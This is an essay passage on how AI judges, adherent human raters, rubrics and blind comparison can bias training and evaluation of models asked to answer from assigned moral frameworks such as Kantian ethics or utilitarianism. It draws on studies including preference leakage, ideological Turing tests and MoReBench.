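In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI judges favour models related to them. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each write answers to 30,000 prompts and trained a copy of the small model Mistral 7B on each set. When GPT-4o and Gemini then compared the two resulting models, each judge tended to prefer the one trained on its own answers. On average, it gave that model a win rate 23.6% higher than the mean of the two judges' win rates for it. The effect fell to 8.9% when the judges were different models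 from the same series as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and to 2.8% when they came from older series. A similar comparison between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 found almost no bias, so judges don't always favour models trained on their own answers.

Much of these judges' preference was for style. In a follow-up test, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style but keep the content, and the bias between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The remaining bias could partly reflect shared values, but other traces of the original models could also explain it. The bias was larger on subjective questions than on those with a definite answer, so it may also be relatively large on moral questions.

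Choosing a grader from another company doesn't guarantee a different leaning. Liu and colleagues took models that they had trained to favour one group's opinions and had them answer questions on unrelated subjects, including school mathematics. Small models from three families that learned from these answers all moved towards the opinions of the model that had supplied the answers, although the training data contained no opinion questions. Two models from different companies could therefore share a leaning if both had learned from a third model's output.

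### Evaluating with the grader that trained the model

Under the formula, training never lowers the average reward, and it raises it unless all answers score the same. A developer who measures faithfulness with the reward model used in training will therefore see an improvement whether or not the answers have become more faithful.

If the reward is zero for B and 0.41 for A in the example with two equally faithful answers, the average reward is 0.30 before training, 0.35 after one round and 0.38 after two. The developer would read this as steady progress, although the model has only replaced one faithful answer with another. If B is instead more faithful by 0.3, the leaking grader still scores A higher by about 0.11. One round of training then raises A's share from 75% to 79%, and the grader's scores indicate that faithfulness has improved when it has declined.

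In one test by Li and colleagues, the same judges supplied the training comparisons and evaluated the result. GPT-4o and Gemini each chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers used DPO to train one copy of Mistral on each judge's choices. The judges then compared the two copies. Their favouritism towards the copy trained on their own choices averaged 5.2%, much less than when the copies were trained on answers the judges had written. The figure comes from one pair of judges and from general questions, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is likely to be for moral frameworks.

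A new judge with the same leaning would also score the drift as progress. A simpler check is to count how many answers reach each conclusion. If the share of utilitarian answers that spare the combatant rises from 75% to 94% over two rounds, the developer can see the change without asking anyone to score faithfulness. The developer can use the count to choose which answers to examine, but not to decide whether the change is an error, since the merciful answer may be the better one.

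### Whether models argue best for what they believe

So far the two answers have been equally well argued. If models argue better for conclusions that match their default values, the sympathetic answer would also earn a higher reward for its quality, and the model's lean would grow faster. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models argue better for such conclusions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* and got conflicting results.

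Researchers asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, for their positions on 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave a consistent answer when the wording changed. The models then debated each other in pairs, each defending both positions in turn, and Claude 3.5 Haiku decided which position was right. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their original position.

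The judge's own views may explain much of this. When both debaters presented their arguments at the same time, the judge chose the same position on a given question 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of who defended it. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, arguments for those beliefs would win more often even if they were no better. Some positions are also easier to defend. One question was whether a judge should accept a bribe, and a model that argues against it is defending its own belief and also has the stronger case.

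When a different judge, GPT-5-chat, compared the arguments, it judged those that went against the writing model's beliefs to be better on clarity, relevance and evidence. Those arguments tended to attack the opponent more directly, which may have made them seem more relevant.

The starting odds and the graders' leaning are enough to produce compounding, even if models don't argue best for what they believe. The quality of the arguments can speed it up or slow it down, and the study suggests that which of these happens may depend on what the grader is asked. A grader asked which case is more convincing may reward the model's own view, while one asked about clarity and evidence may reward the opposite view. In the example, a quality advantage of 0.2 for A would raise the odds after one round from 6.75 to 1 to about 10 to 1, or 91%. The same advantage for B would reduce them to 4.5 to 1, or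 82%. B would need an advantage of 0.41 to keep the model at its original 3 to 1.

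## Raters who hold the view being voiced

A developer who worries that graders' values will distort faithfulness scores could recruit graders who hold the assigned framework, so that utilitarians score utilitarian answers and Catholics score Catholic ones. These graders, called adherent raters here, know the view from holding it themselves and have no obvious reason to soften it to suit an outsider's values.

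### Why adherents might grade better

An adherent's values can make her bias less harmful, even though her λ in the formula S = F + λA + e may be as large as anyone's. Suppose an act utilitarian who accepts that the surgeon should kill one patient to save five is comparing two answers to that case. The answer that recommends operating is more faithful and also closer to her own view, so any leakage pushes her scores in the right direction. If the rater is instead horrified by the killing, leakage pushes her scores in the wrong direction.

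Adherents have this advantage only if their version of the framework matches the one in the prompt. If the prompt asks for the position in Kant's 1797 essay and the rater is a Kantian who agrees with Korsgaard, her sympathies can mislead her as much as an outsider's would.

Raters who hold a view may also notice mistakes that outsiders would make themselves. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, a study with 3,200 human participants, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) put open questions to Americans from 16 demographic groups. They also had other people and four language models answer as if they belonged to those groups. On a question about life as a person with impaired vision, they compared each model's answers with both sets of human answers on six measures of similarity. The models' answers were significantly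 closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons. Asked for such a person's thoughts on immigration, one model began, "While I may not be able to visually observe the nuances" of the border. A rater with impaired vision would probably find this odd, though a sighted rater might take it for insight.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn the outsider's version because text that names a group often comes from people outside it. The effect varied by group in the models they studied, which date from 2023. It may be weaker for moral theories, since utilitarians and Kantians have written at length about their own views. However, critics have also written a lot about those views, and they use the Transplant case against utilitarianism.

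Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side of a political question "in ways that side would recognize and support", a standard that seems to call for raters who hold the view being described. But the evaluation covered by Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* used AI models as graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers for even-handedness, and GPT-5 checked a sample of 250 prompts. Such a test can detect unequal treatment, but it can't show whether either side would recognize its own view.

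### The ideological Turing test

In Alan Turing's test, a machine passes if a human judge can't reliably tell it from a person in conversation. On the website Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan (2011) adapted this into an ideological Turing test, which people pass if adherents of a view they reject can't tell them from fellow adherents. The economist Paul Krugman had said that liberals can explain conservative positions but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who was not a liberal. He proposed that Krugman then do the same among libertarians.

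A developer choosing raters wants to test the judges, but Caplan meant his test to measure the imitators. A pass is hard to interpret because the imitator may have understood the view, or the judges may have missed what was wrong. An imitator can also pass by repeating stereotypes, if adherents often say the same things.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, recruited 600 people on opposite sides of three issues disputed in the UK. Each person wrote three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people, also from both sides, then each rated 60 reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), without knowing which side the writers were on. An imitation passed if raters on the imitated side scored it at least as high as their average score, rounded to a whole point, for reasons written by their own side.

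| Raters | Mean rating of their own side's reasons | Mean rating of opponents' imitations | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| Leave voters (Brexit) | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |
| Remain voters (Brexit) | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |
| Supporters of Covid-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Opponents of Covid-19 vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |

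Every group agreed less with the imitations than with reasons from its own side, by 0.03 to 0.75 points. Brand and colleagues do not decide whether the pass rates show surprising success or surprising failure.

The study is limited evidence of whether adherents can detect unfaithful answers, because Brand and colleagues asked raters only how much they agreed with each reason. Vegans will agree with a reason that many vegans give, even if the writer knows nothing else about veganism. This was intentional, since the researchers wanted to measure familiarity with the reasons people really give, good or bad. The researchers also removed insults and put every reason in the first person, which made hostile imitations harder to spot.

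Using agreement as the measure caused a further problem with the non-vegans. Their average rating for their own side's reasons rounded to 4, "neither agree nor disagree", so an imitation could pass without convincing anyone. When Brand and colleagues required a rating of "agree" or "strongly agree", the pass rate fell from 71% to 32% among non-vegans but stayed at 71% among vegans. Non-vegans even agreed slightly more with arguments for veganism than with arguments against it. A developer should therefore not assume that everyone who identifies with a group is attached to its arguments.

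Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study in which adherents had to detect imitations. The researchers recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans online and had each write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican. Half wrote about their real party, and half pretended to belong to the other. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 Democrats and Republicans then each judged 16 statements as real or fake and could earn up to $4 for judging correctly.

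Readers correctly judged whether a statement was real about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. This held for Democrats reading Democratic statements and for Republicans reading Republican ones. Neither group was detectably better at judging its own side's statements than the other side's. People who identified strongly with their party did no better than moderates. Readers called too many statements real, and they were no more accurate when they felt confident.

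These results are evidence against the idea that adherents can sense when someone is faking their view. They do not show that adherents miss unfaithful content, because an outsider can write a faithful statement. If the fake statements described the parties' positions correctly, a good faithfulness rater should have scored them as highly as the real ones. Readers rated the fake statements as equally partisan, so the writers had not obviously exaggerated or softened the other side's views. One statistical model told real from fake about 70% of the time, so the texts did differ, though perhaps only in style.

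The task was also easy for imitators. Most Americans know where the parties stand on abortion and immigration, and 100 words leave room for little else. Few people know as much about Kantian ethics, and an answer to a dilemma has to apply the theory as well as state it. Imitators should therefore make more mistakes in such answers, which would give raters more errors to notice.

### Exaggerated and softened imitations

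In Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test*, the psychologist Clark McCauley describes a 1972 experiment by Dawes, Singer and Lemons. Students who supported the Vietnam War ("hawks") and students who opposed it ("doves") wrote statements that a typical hawk or dove on campus would endorse. Other hawks and doves then accepted or rejected the statements attributed to their own side. Hawks rejected 16 of 40 hawk statements written by doves as too extreme, compared with 11 of 40 written by hawks. Doves rejected 9 of 40 dove statements written by hawks and 8 of 40 written by doves.

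If a developer had used these rejections to find imitations, the hawks' rejections would have caught 40% of the imitations and wrongly flagged 27.5% of the genuine statements. The doves' rejections would have caught 22.5% and wrongly flagged 20%. McCauley describes the doves' exaggeration of hawk views as significant, but the counts alone could easily differ this much by chance. At best, the experiment suggests that people sometimes recognize a caricature of their own view.

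Grader leakage more often favors answers that soften a view than answers that exaggerate it. A sympathetic reading usually makes a framework milder, as when an answer finds some reason why an act utilitarian surgeon need not operate. In *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans asked American partisans to describe the most common arguments for and against Obamacare and rewarded them for doing well. Their imitations of the other side's arguments were generally less extreme than the genuine ones, and partisans had limited success in telling the two apart. Adherents may therefore be worse at noticing a softened version of their view than an exaggerated one, but this is only a suspicion because the two experiments differed in many ways.

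Before hiring raters, a developer can have candidates score a mix of faithful, caricatured and softened answers prepared by people who know the framework. A candidate who rejects the caricatures but passes the softened answers would be a poor safeguard against sympathetic reading.

### Where adherents go wrong

Raters may prefer a flattering version of their own view. A utilitarian tired of hearing her theory called monstrous may welcome an answer that appeals to lost trust in hospitals, even if no one would find out in the scenario given. Another utilitarian may take pride in accepting hard conclusions and mark down a fair point about side effects. The standard of what a side would "recognize and support" doesn't settle which rater is right, because people can support an answer for making their view look good.

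Adherents may also check an argument less carefully when they like its conclusion, as the students in Evans and colleagues' experiments seemed to do. A convinced Kantian may therefore fail to notice when an answer reaches the strict verdict on lying through the un-Kantian argument that honesty usually works out best. Adherents are probably better judges of an answer's conclusion than of the steps that lead to it.

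People within a tradition also disagree with each other. The law professor Ilya Somin described this problem in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), after doing badly on the test himself. Someone imitating a libertarian has to choose between defending natural rights, as Robert Nozick did, and arguing that free markets make people better off, as David Friedman does. Either way, some libertarians can say that the imitator got them wrong. Similarly, a rater who holds the strict view of lying would say that an answer following Korsgaard gets Kantians wrong. If the prompt says only "a Kantian", the average score then depends partly on how many Kantians of each kind the developer happened to recruit. The developer could fix this by naming the branch in the prompt and recruiting raters from it, but suitable raters would be harder to find.

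People who hold a view are not always experts on it. A lifelong churchgoer may know what her congregation does but not what her church teaches about killing in war, and she may fill the gap with her own opinion. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an experiment in which knowledge made a clear difference. The philosopher Daniel Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, and a version of GPT-3 trained on his writings produced four answers to each. Participants tried to pick out Dennett's own answers. The 25 experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time, while people with no background in philosophy were close to the 20% expected from guessing.

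Even the experts missed about half, and the review *From Text to Discovery* (2026) notes that they did worse than expected. As with the party statements, though, an answer that Dennett didn't write could still represent his views correctly. People without expertise may reward fluency rather than accuracy. 404 Media reports that 948 people in the UK judged AI impersonations of guests on the debate programme *Question Time* more authentic than the guests' real answers.

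Finally, some academic theories have few adherents. Millions of people could rate Catholic answers, but a developer would struggle to find a few dozen followers of Gauthier's contractarianism. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, one inherited leaning became small at roughly 100,000 comparisons. If 20 adherents had to supply that many, each would make 5,000, which at two minutes per comparison would take about 167 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. The reward model would also learn the quirks of those 20 people. For such theories, adherents could more realistically check a few hundred answers than supply the training data.

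### Adherents, experts and mixed panels

An expert who doesn't hold the framework can know it as well as an adherent does and has less reason to favour it. Timmermann's treatment of Kant's essay shows that a specialist can be this detached. But an expert who is neutral towards a theory still has moral views, and a scholar of utilitarianism may find killing the combatant repugnant. A specialist who has spent years arguing for one reading of Kant may also be less willing than an ordinary Kantian to accept a rival one.

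For an academic theory, experts are probably the better graders, because they mainly have to judge what follows from written principles. For a living religion, graders need to know how the community applies its teachings, so trained adherents such as clergy or religious scholars would be better than outside academics or ordinary believers. This judgment rests on indirect evidence, because nobody has compared these groups on faithfulness scores.

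Another approach is to use a mixed panel, which relies on raters' biases cancelling out. In the earlier example, answers A (sparing the combatant) and B (killing him) are equally faithful, the model starts at 3 to 1 for A, and raters who lean towards sparing choose A 60% of the time. If these raters make up 80% of the panel, and the other 20% lean equally strongly the other way and choose A 40% of the time, A receives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 56% of the votes. That gives odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27. With β at 2, training multiplies the model's initial odds of 3 to 1 by 1.27 squared, or 1.62, giving about 4.9 to 1.

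The last column of the table covers the case where B is more faithful by 0.3, so training should reduce A's share. The percentages in brackets are A's share after one round.

| Panel | Votes for A when equally faithful | Odds of A when equally faithful | Odds of A when B is more faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lean towards sparing | 60% | 6.75 to 1 (87%) | 3.7 to 1 (79%) |
| 80% towards sparing, 20% towards killing | 56% | 4.9 to 1 (83%) | 2.7 to 1 (73%) |
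| Even split | 50% | 3 to 1 (75%) | 1.7 to 1 (63%) |
| Raters with no leaning | 50% | 3 to 1 (75%) | 1.6 to 1 (62%) |

A 20% minority reduces the leakage, but much of it remains. When B is more faithful, the 80–20 panel barely moves the model from its starting share of 75%. An even split performs almost as well as raters with no leaning.

However, even a perfectly balanced panel removes only the grader leakage. The model still leans 3 to 1 when the answers are equally faithful, so the developer has to correct that another way, such as with the balanced example answers that worked for Liu and colleagues.

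Having equal numbers of raters from each side is also not enough if one side feels more strongly. If raters who lean towards killing choose A 30% of the time and those who lean towards sparing choose it 60% of the time, an even split gives A 45% of the votes, and training would push the model towards B for no good reason. The panel would need two raters who lean towards sparing for every one who leans towards killing. The developer can't know this ratio in advance, but could estimate it by having both groups score pairs of answers that experts have agreed are equally faithful.

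The same arithmetic applies to a panel of adherents only. If 80% of the available utilitarians prefer the merciful reading, recruiting at random will reproduce the 80–20 split. Recruiting equal numbers from the two groups would solve this, as would averaging each group's scores separately and weighting the two averages equally. The second method makes the smaller group's random errors count for more, so that group still needs enough members to give a stable average.

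### Using adherents' words instead of their ratings

People who hold a view can contribute without scoring answers if they have already written about what they think. Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, used about 100,000 comments that candidates for the Swiss parliament had written for smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates. The comments explained their positions on around 200 policy questions across three elections.

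The untrained models showed what looks like answerer leakage. Asked whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities, ChatGPT answered yes for all four main parties, from the centre-left SP to the right-wing SVP. After training, a small Llama 3 model answering for the SVP wrote that promoting low-achieving pupils was not the solution.

Stammbach and colleagues trained the model on comparisons between candidates' comments. For a question put to a member of one party, the preferred answer was a comment by a candidate from that party, and the rejected answer was a comment on the same question by a candidate from another party. Training made text like the preferred comments more likely and text like the rejected ones less likely. The candidate's party determined which comment was preferred, so no rater's opinion could affect the result.

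The researchers then scored how closely each model's answers resembled real comments on questions kept out of training, with higher scores meaning a closer match. The trained model scored 0.64, compared with 0.24 for ChatGPT and 0.16 for GPT-4o. Showing ChatGPT a few example comments raised its score to 0.49, so a developer can get part of the benefit without training. The score reflects style as well as content, so a model that had only learned to write like a Swiss candidate might also score higher.

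A human judge also compared the answers and preferred the trained model's in about 60% of cases. The judge had a degree in political science and could consult real comments, but the researchers did not recruit the judge as a supporter of any party. The trained model won 60% of the comparisons decided on accuracy but only 44% of those decided on nuance. The researchers discussed 40 comparisons at length among themselves, with help from the mayor of a Swiss city, and used their verdicts as a reference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with these verdicts was 0.61 when the judge felt sure of the party's position and 0.34 when the judge was close to guessing. Asking raters how well they know a position, and discarding scores from those who don't know it well, therefore looks like an easy safeguard for any panel.

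Labelling comments by party creates its own errors. When two parties agree on a question, the method counts a comment from the second party as wrong even if it would represent the first party well. Candidates also write to win votes, so their comments may flatter their party's views as much as an adherent's ratings would.

Moral frameworks offer less suitable material. No collection exists of thousands of short comments by Kantians on the same 200 dilemmas, so a developer would have to work from essays and books that seldom discuss the case at hand. The choice of texts can also bias the model, even if no rater scores its answers. A developer who includes Korsgaard's essay but leaves out Kant's reply to Constant will train the model on the sympathetic reading of Kant.

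## Written criteria and blind comparison

Besides changing who grades, a developer can change what the grader decides and what she sees. A rubric replaces one overall judgment with a list of narrower ones, such as whether the answer counts everyone's welfare equally. Blind comparison hides information that could let the grader's preferences affect her judgment, such as the name of the model that wrote an answer.

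### A rubric for each framework

*MoReBench* applies rubrics to assigned frameworks in MoReBench-Theory, a set of 150 scenarios, with 30 for each of five theories: Kantian ethics, Bentham's act utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics, Gauthier's contractarianism, and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that permit an act. As in the rest of the benchmark, experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria and gave each one a weight from −3 to +3. A weight of +3 marks a point without which the answer is fundamentally flawed, and −3 marks an error severe enough to make the answer harmful, deeply unethical or invalid.

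The answering model receives the scenario, the name of the theory and a definition of it. The AI judge, GPT-oss-120b, then decides whether the response meets each criterion, yes or no. The score is the share of the total weight that the response earns by meeting the positive criteria and avoiding the negative ones.

This procedure makes it harder for a judge to favour a less faithful answer because it is kinder. The experts have already set the weight of each criterion, and an answer gets no credit for kindness unless they listed it as one.

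The experts worked from definitions of the five theories, which settle some questions of interpretation and leave others open. The utilitarian definition lets well-being mean happiness, satisfied preferences or fulfilled needs, although Bentham counted only pleasure and pain. The Kantian definition treats the Formula of Universal Law and the Formula of Humanity as equivalent, but Korsgaard's argument about the murderer at the door depends on the two giving different verdicts. The definition also doesn't mention lying, so an expert writing criteria for a case about a lie would have to choose between the strict view and Korsgaard's, or find wording that allows both.

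### Explaining the gaps between frameworks

*MoReBench* bases its average scores for the five theories on the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering. For commercial models, this is usually a summary of the reasoning, not the original text. The results for the final answers, which users read, are somewhat different.

| Framework | Mean score for reasoning | Mean score for final answers |
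|---|---|---|
| Kantian ethics | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlon's contractualism | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Virtue ethics | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 56.7 | 68.8 |

In the final answers, the gap between Kantian ethics and virtue ethics shrinks from 7.9 points to 3.9. Contractarianism stays well behind, 8.6 points below Kantian ethics.

A theory could score lower because models reason badly within it, because the experts wrote more demanding criteria for it, because the judge is less likely to mark criteria as met in answers that follow it, or because its 30 scenarios are harder. *MoReBench* found the differences between theories highly significant (p < 0.001) after accounting for overall differences between models. This shows that the 14 models tend to share the same pattern. Every model faced the same scenarios and rubrics, so the analysis can't show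 that the pattern would hold with new ones.

A developer could narrow down the cause by having specialists in each theory write answers and scoring them with the same rubrics and judge. If excellent contractarian answers by people who know Gauthier's work also scored about nine points below excellent Kantian ones, the models' reasoning would not explain the gap.

*MoReBench* tested candidate judges on 7,176 yes-or-no decisions about answers to 100 scenarios from the general part of the benchmark. On a measure where 100 means identical labels, GPT-oss-120b scored 77.2 against one expert's labels, about as well as a second expert, who scored 74.9. However, the models that wrote those answers were told not to subscribe to any particular moral theory. The test therefore covers criteria such as whether an answer mentions a risk, but doesn't show whether GPT-oss-120b would be as accurate on criteria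 that require a conclusion strongly opposed to its own values.

### How a criterion can carry a moral view

*MoReBench* prints only one rubric in full, from its general part. In the scenario, a climbing team in the Himalayas must decide whether to press on for the sake of medical research, although one climber shows signs of altitude sickness. Most of the criteria are uncontroversial, such as the one that gives an answer 3 points for weighing the value of the research against the climber's well-being. Another takes away 3 points for claiming that either choice is "universally the correct option". That penalty is reasonable in a rubric meant to be neutral between theories, but it would be a mistake in a Kantian rubric, since a Kantian may well hold that duty settles the matter.

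The instructions to the experts could introduce similar mistakes into the rubrics for particular theories. Both parts of the benchmark use the same categories of criteria, including one for answers that avoid illegal or harmful advice. Reviewers also had instructions to remove criteria that assume controversial normative claims, meaning claims many moral philosophers reject. Almost all the distinctive claims of a moral theory are controversial in this sense. The printed instructions make no exception for rubrics for particular theories, though reviewers may have made one themselves.

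Suppose an expert writes an act-utilitarian rubric for the case of a surgeon who could kill one patient to save five, and the prompt rules out discovery. One answer recommends operating, and the other recommends against it because patients would lose trust in hospitals, which can't happen if nobody finds out. The table shows an invented rubric and how a perfectly accurate judge would apply it.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer that operates | Answer that cites lost trust |
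|---|---|---|---|
| Counts each person's welfare equally | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the results of both options | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Reaches the conclusion that the stated facts support | +3 | Yes | No |
| Considers public trust in hospitals | +2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends killing a patient | −3 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **64%** | **79%** |

With only the first three criteria, the answer that recommends operating would score 100% and the other 67%. Adding the last two reverses the order, even though the judge makes no errors. Neither of these two criteria measures faithfulness to act utilitarianism in this case, though each looks sensible alone, since good doctors care about public trust and many developers would want to penalise advice to kill. Any limit on harmful advice should be scored separately.

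### A test with opposite conclusions

*MoReBench* checked whether its general rubrics favour some conclusions over others. For 30 dilemmas with two options each, six experts wrote high-quality arguments for a randomly chosen option, and five other experts argued for the other. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.56). *MoReBench* concludes that the rubrics do not favour one line of reasoning over another.

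Because the sides are chosen at random, this test can barely detect a moral leaning. If every rubric favoured the more merciful option by 0.2, each set would contain about 15 merciful arguments by chance, so both averages would rise by about the same amount and the difference would stay near zero. To find such a leaning, researchers would have to group the arguments by what they recommend, such as mercy or severity, and compare the averages of those groups.

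The test is also imprecise. A difference of 0.02 with the reported t-statistic of 0.59 implies a standard error of about 0.034, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.09. These data are consistent with a real advantage of 0.08 for one set, which is as large as the gap between Kantian ethics and virtue ethics in the models' reasoning. Comparing the two arguments about each dilemma directly would probably have narrowed the interval, because some rubrics are harder to satisfy than others.

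In another check, the researchers ranked how highly each of 14 models prioritised 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and care, and found no significant correlation between any of these rankings and the models' scores for moral reasoning. With so few models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant, and the one for protection reached 0.51. A rubric that favoured models with particular values could therefore easily have passed this check.

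### Narrow and broad criteria

The instructions also told the experts to write general criteria, each describing something that most good answers would contain rather than one particular line of argument. To check whether the experts had followed this rule, Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had GPT-5.4 examine all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public scenarios in the general part and rewrite those that broke it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the changes. The two models rewrote 5,043 criteria, or 44%.

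One scenario concerns someone who is reluctant to take medication. The original criterion required the answer to say that habitually ignoring a therapist's advice would set a bad precedent. The new one requires it to address the importance of the therapist's recommendation while considering the person's reasons for hesitating. A good answer could easily omit the point about precedent, but it would be odd to leave out the recommendation.

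When Zhu and Lazar scored the same answers again, the average for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. That 18.4-point increase is twice the gap between the models' reasoning scores for Kantian ethics and contractarianism. A gap as large as the one *MoReBench* found could therefore arise solely because experts on one theory wrote somewhat narrower criteria than experts on another.

The 44% figure depends on which model does the checking. In a sample of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three AI judges, and all three agreed in failing only 23.8% of the human-written criteria. The judges also passed AI-written criteria more often than human-written ones. Models may follow the rule better than philosophers do, or AI judges may be biased toward criteria that resemble their own.

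Zhu and Lazar take the higher scores as evidence that models reason about morality better than the benchmark suggested. That may be right, but the new criteria are also very easy to meet, and a developer can't use a criterion that almost every answer meets to judge which answer is more faithful. Five models that had scored between 52 and 59 scored between 94 and 97 on the rewritten criteria. After the change, Google's small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 overall and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9.

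Criteria for an answer written from an assigned moral framework can be too narrow or too broad. For example, a prompt might ask for a Kantian's view on lying to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. The narrow criterion "concludes that the householder may not lie" would fail Korsgaard's answer, which is also faithful to the framework but permits the lie because the murderer has concealed his purpose. The broad criterion "considers whether the lie respects everyone involved" could pass an answer that merely weighs the friend's life against a small falsehood and calls this respect. The judge has to decide whether that counts, and its own sympathies can affect the decision. A better criterion would accept an answer that either forbids the lie for Kant's reasons or permits it for Korsgaard's. A second criterion could penalize answers that only compare the harms. Writing such criteria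 takes an expert who knows the disputes within the theory, and they work only for the readings she thinks of.

### Wording, length and the choice of criteria

Small differences in wording also affect the judge's decisions. Zhu and Lazar matched human criteria with AI-written ones that made the same or a closely related point, then had the judge apply both to the same answers. In one scenario, a student wants to bring a German shepherd to college. The human criterion required the answer to assess honestly whether a small dormitory room is "a suitable and humane environment" for the dog. The AI-written criterion required it to consider the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit the dog. The judge found that the same answer failed the human criterion but met the AI-written one. Across 5,181 such pairs, answers met the human criteria 81.4% of the time and the AI-written ones 89.4%.

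Words such as "honestly" and "humane" require the judge to make its own value judgment. In a rubric for assigned frameworks, a criterion such as "shows proper respect for human life" would let the judge's values affect the score of every utilitarian answer about killing. Those values would affect the score much less if the criterion were "states how many people live and die under each option."

Rubrics also penalise omissions, though an answer can be faithful without covering everything. Zhu and Lazar asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write rubrics for 100 scenarios. Its rubrics covered 89% of the human criteria by weight, but its answers to the same scenarios scored only 71%, so it evidently left out many considerations that it could identify.

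Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria. In *MoReBench*'s theory set, the final answers of the largest Qwen3 model averaged 7,960 characters and scored 78.0, while those of Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 2,563 characters and scored 64.2. *MoReBench* also corrects for length by reporting the score per 1,000 characters, which is 25.0 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 9.8 for the Qwen3 model. Neither score shows which model followed the theories more closely.

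A developer who has AI models write the rubrics may change which considerations earn points. Across 100 scenarios, Zhu and Lazar compared criteria that appeared only in human rubrics with criteria that appeared only in rubrics written by 11 models. About 36% of the human-only criteria concerned consequences, harm or benefit, compared with 15% of the model-only ones. Practical wisdom and framing, which includes presenting a dilemma in a balanced way, accounted for 45% of the model-only criteria and 21% of the human-only ones. These percentages are rough because an AI model assigned the categories, and all the rubrics were meant to be neutral between theories. Still, a user who asks for Bentham's view of a case wants the consequences, and a rubric that rewards balance could favour answers that soften his conclusion.

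A rubric therefore divides the grader's discretion between the experts, who choose the criteria and their weights, and the judge, who decides whether an answer meets each one. The experts' choices are easier to inspect, because adherents and critics of a theory can read the list and object before anyone scores an answer. Reviewing the list may be the best use of adherents who are too few to supply training data. But a biased criterion affects every answer that the rubric scores, and agreement among judges won't reveal it, since they all apply the same list. Scale AI, which helped build *MoReBench*, suggests using the benchmark's rubrics to train models. A model trained this way would learn to satisfy any biased criteria along with the sound ones.

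### What a developer can hide from a grader

The author is the easiest thing to hide. A grader who knows that an answer came from the newest model may expect it to be better. She may still recognise the model's style after its name is removed, so the developer could also have one editor, human or AI, reword all the answers. However, an editor with strong moral views may soften an argument while rewording it. Hiding the author also doesn't hide the conclusion, so a grader who is horrified by the surgeon's killing may still mark down an answer that recommends it.

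The assigned framework is harder to hide, because a grader can't judge faithfulness without knowing what the answer should be faithful to. But the developer can leave out the framework's name and supply only its principles. For utilitarianism, the grader would read that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, counting everyone equally. This might help a grader who dislikes the theory because of its reputation, but would do little for one who dislikes what the principles imply. Anyone who has studied philosophy will also recognise the theory from its principles.

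If the form asks which answer is "better" or "more ethical", a rater may reasonably give her own moral verdict. The developer can instead ask which answer follows the stated principles more closely and offer the choices "1" and "2". When researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with numbers, AI safety judges became more than twice as steerable. The gain may not carry over to moral frameworks, but the change is easy to try.

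Developers can hardly ever hide an answer's conclusion from the grader, because an argument that five lives outweigh one reveals it even if the final sentence is deleted. They can instead have the grader compare answers that reach the same conclusion, so that the grader's opinion of it largely cancels out. These comparisons can train a reward model to score an argument from Kant's principles higher than one about whether honesty usually works out best. Training it to recognize which conclusion the principles support also requires comparisons between answers that reach different conclusions.

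Hiding the instruction behind a text doesn't remove a grader's preferences about its content. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) had seven open models write pairs of articles on political topics, one from a Democratic perspective and one from a Republican perspective. Each model then chose the article it preferred from each of its own pairs, with the order shuffled and the instructions removed. All seven chose the Democratic article more often, from 52% of the time for a Cohere model to 76% for Microsoft's Phi-4. The models may have written better Democratic articles, in which case their choices partly reflect quality. Even so, the result shows that a judge can consistently favour one side without being told which side a text represents.

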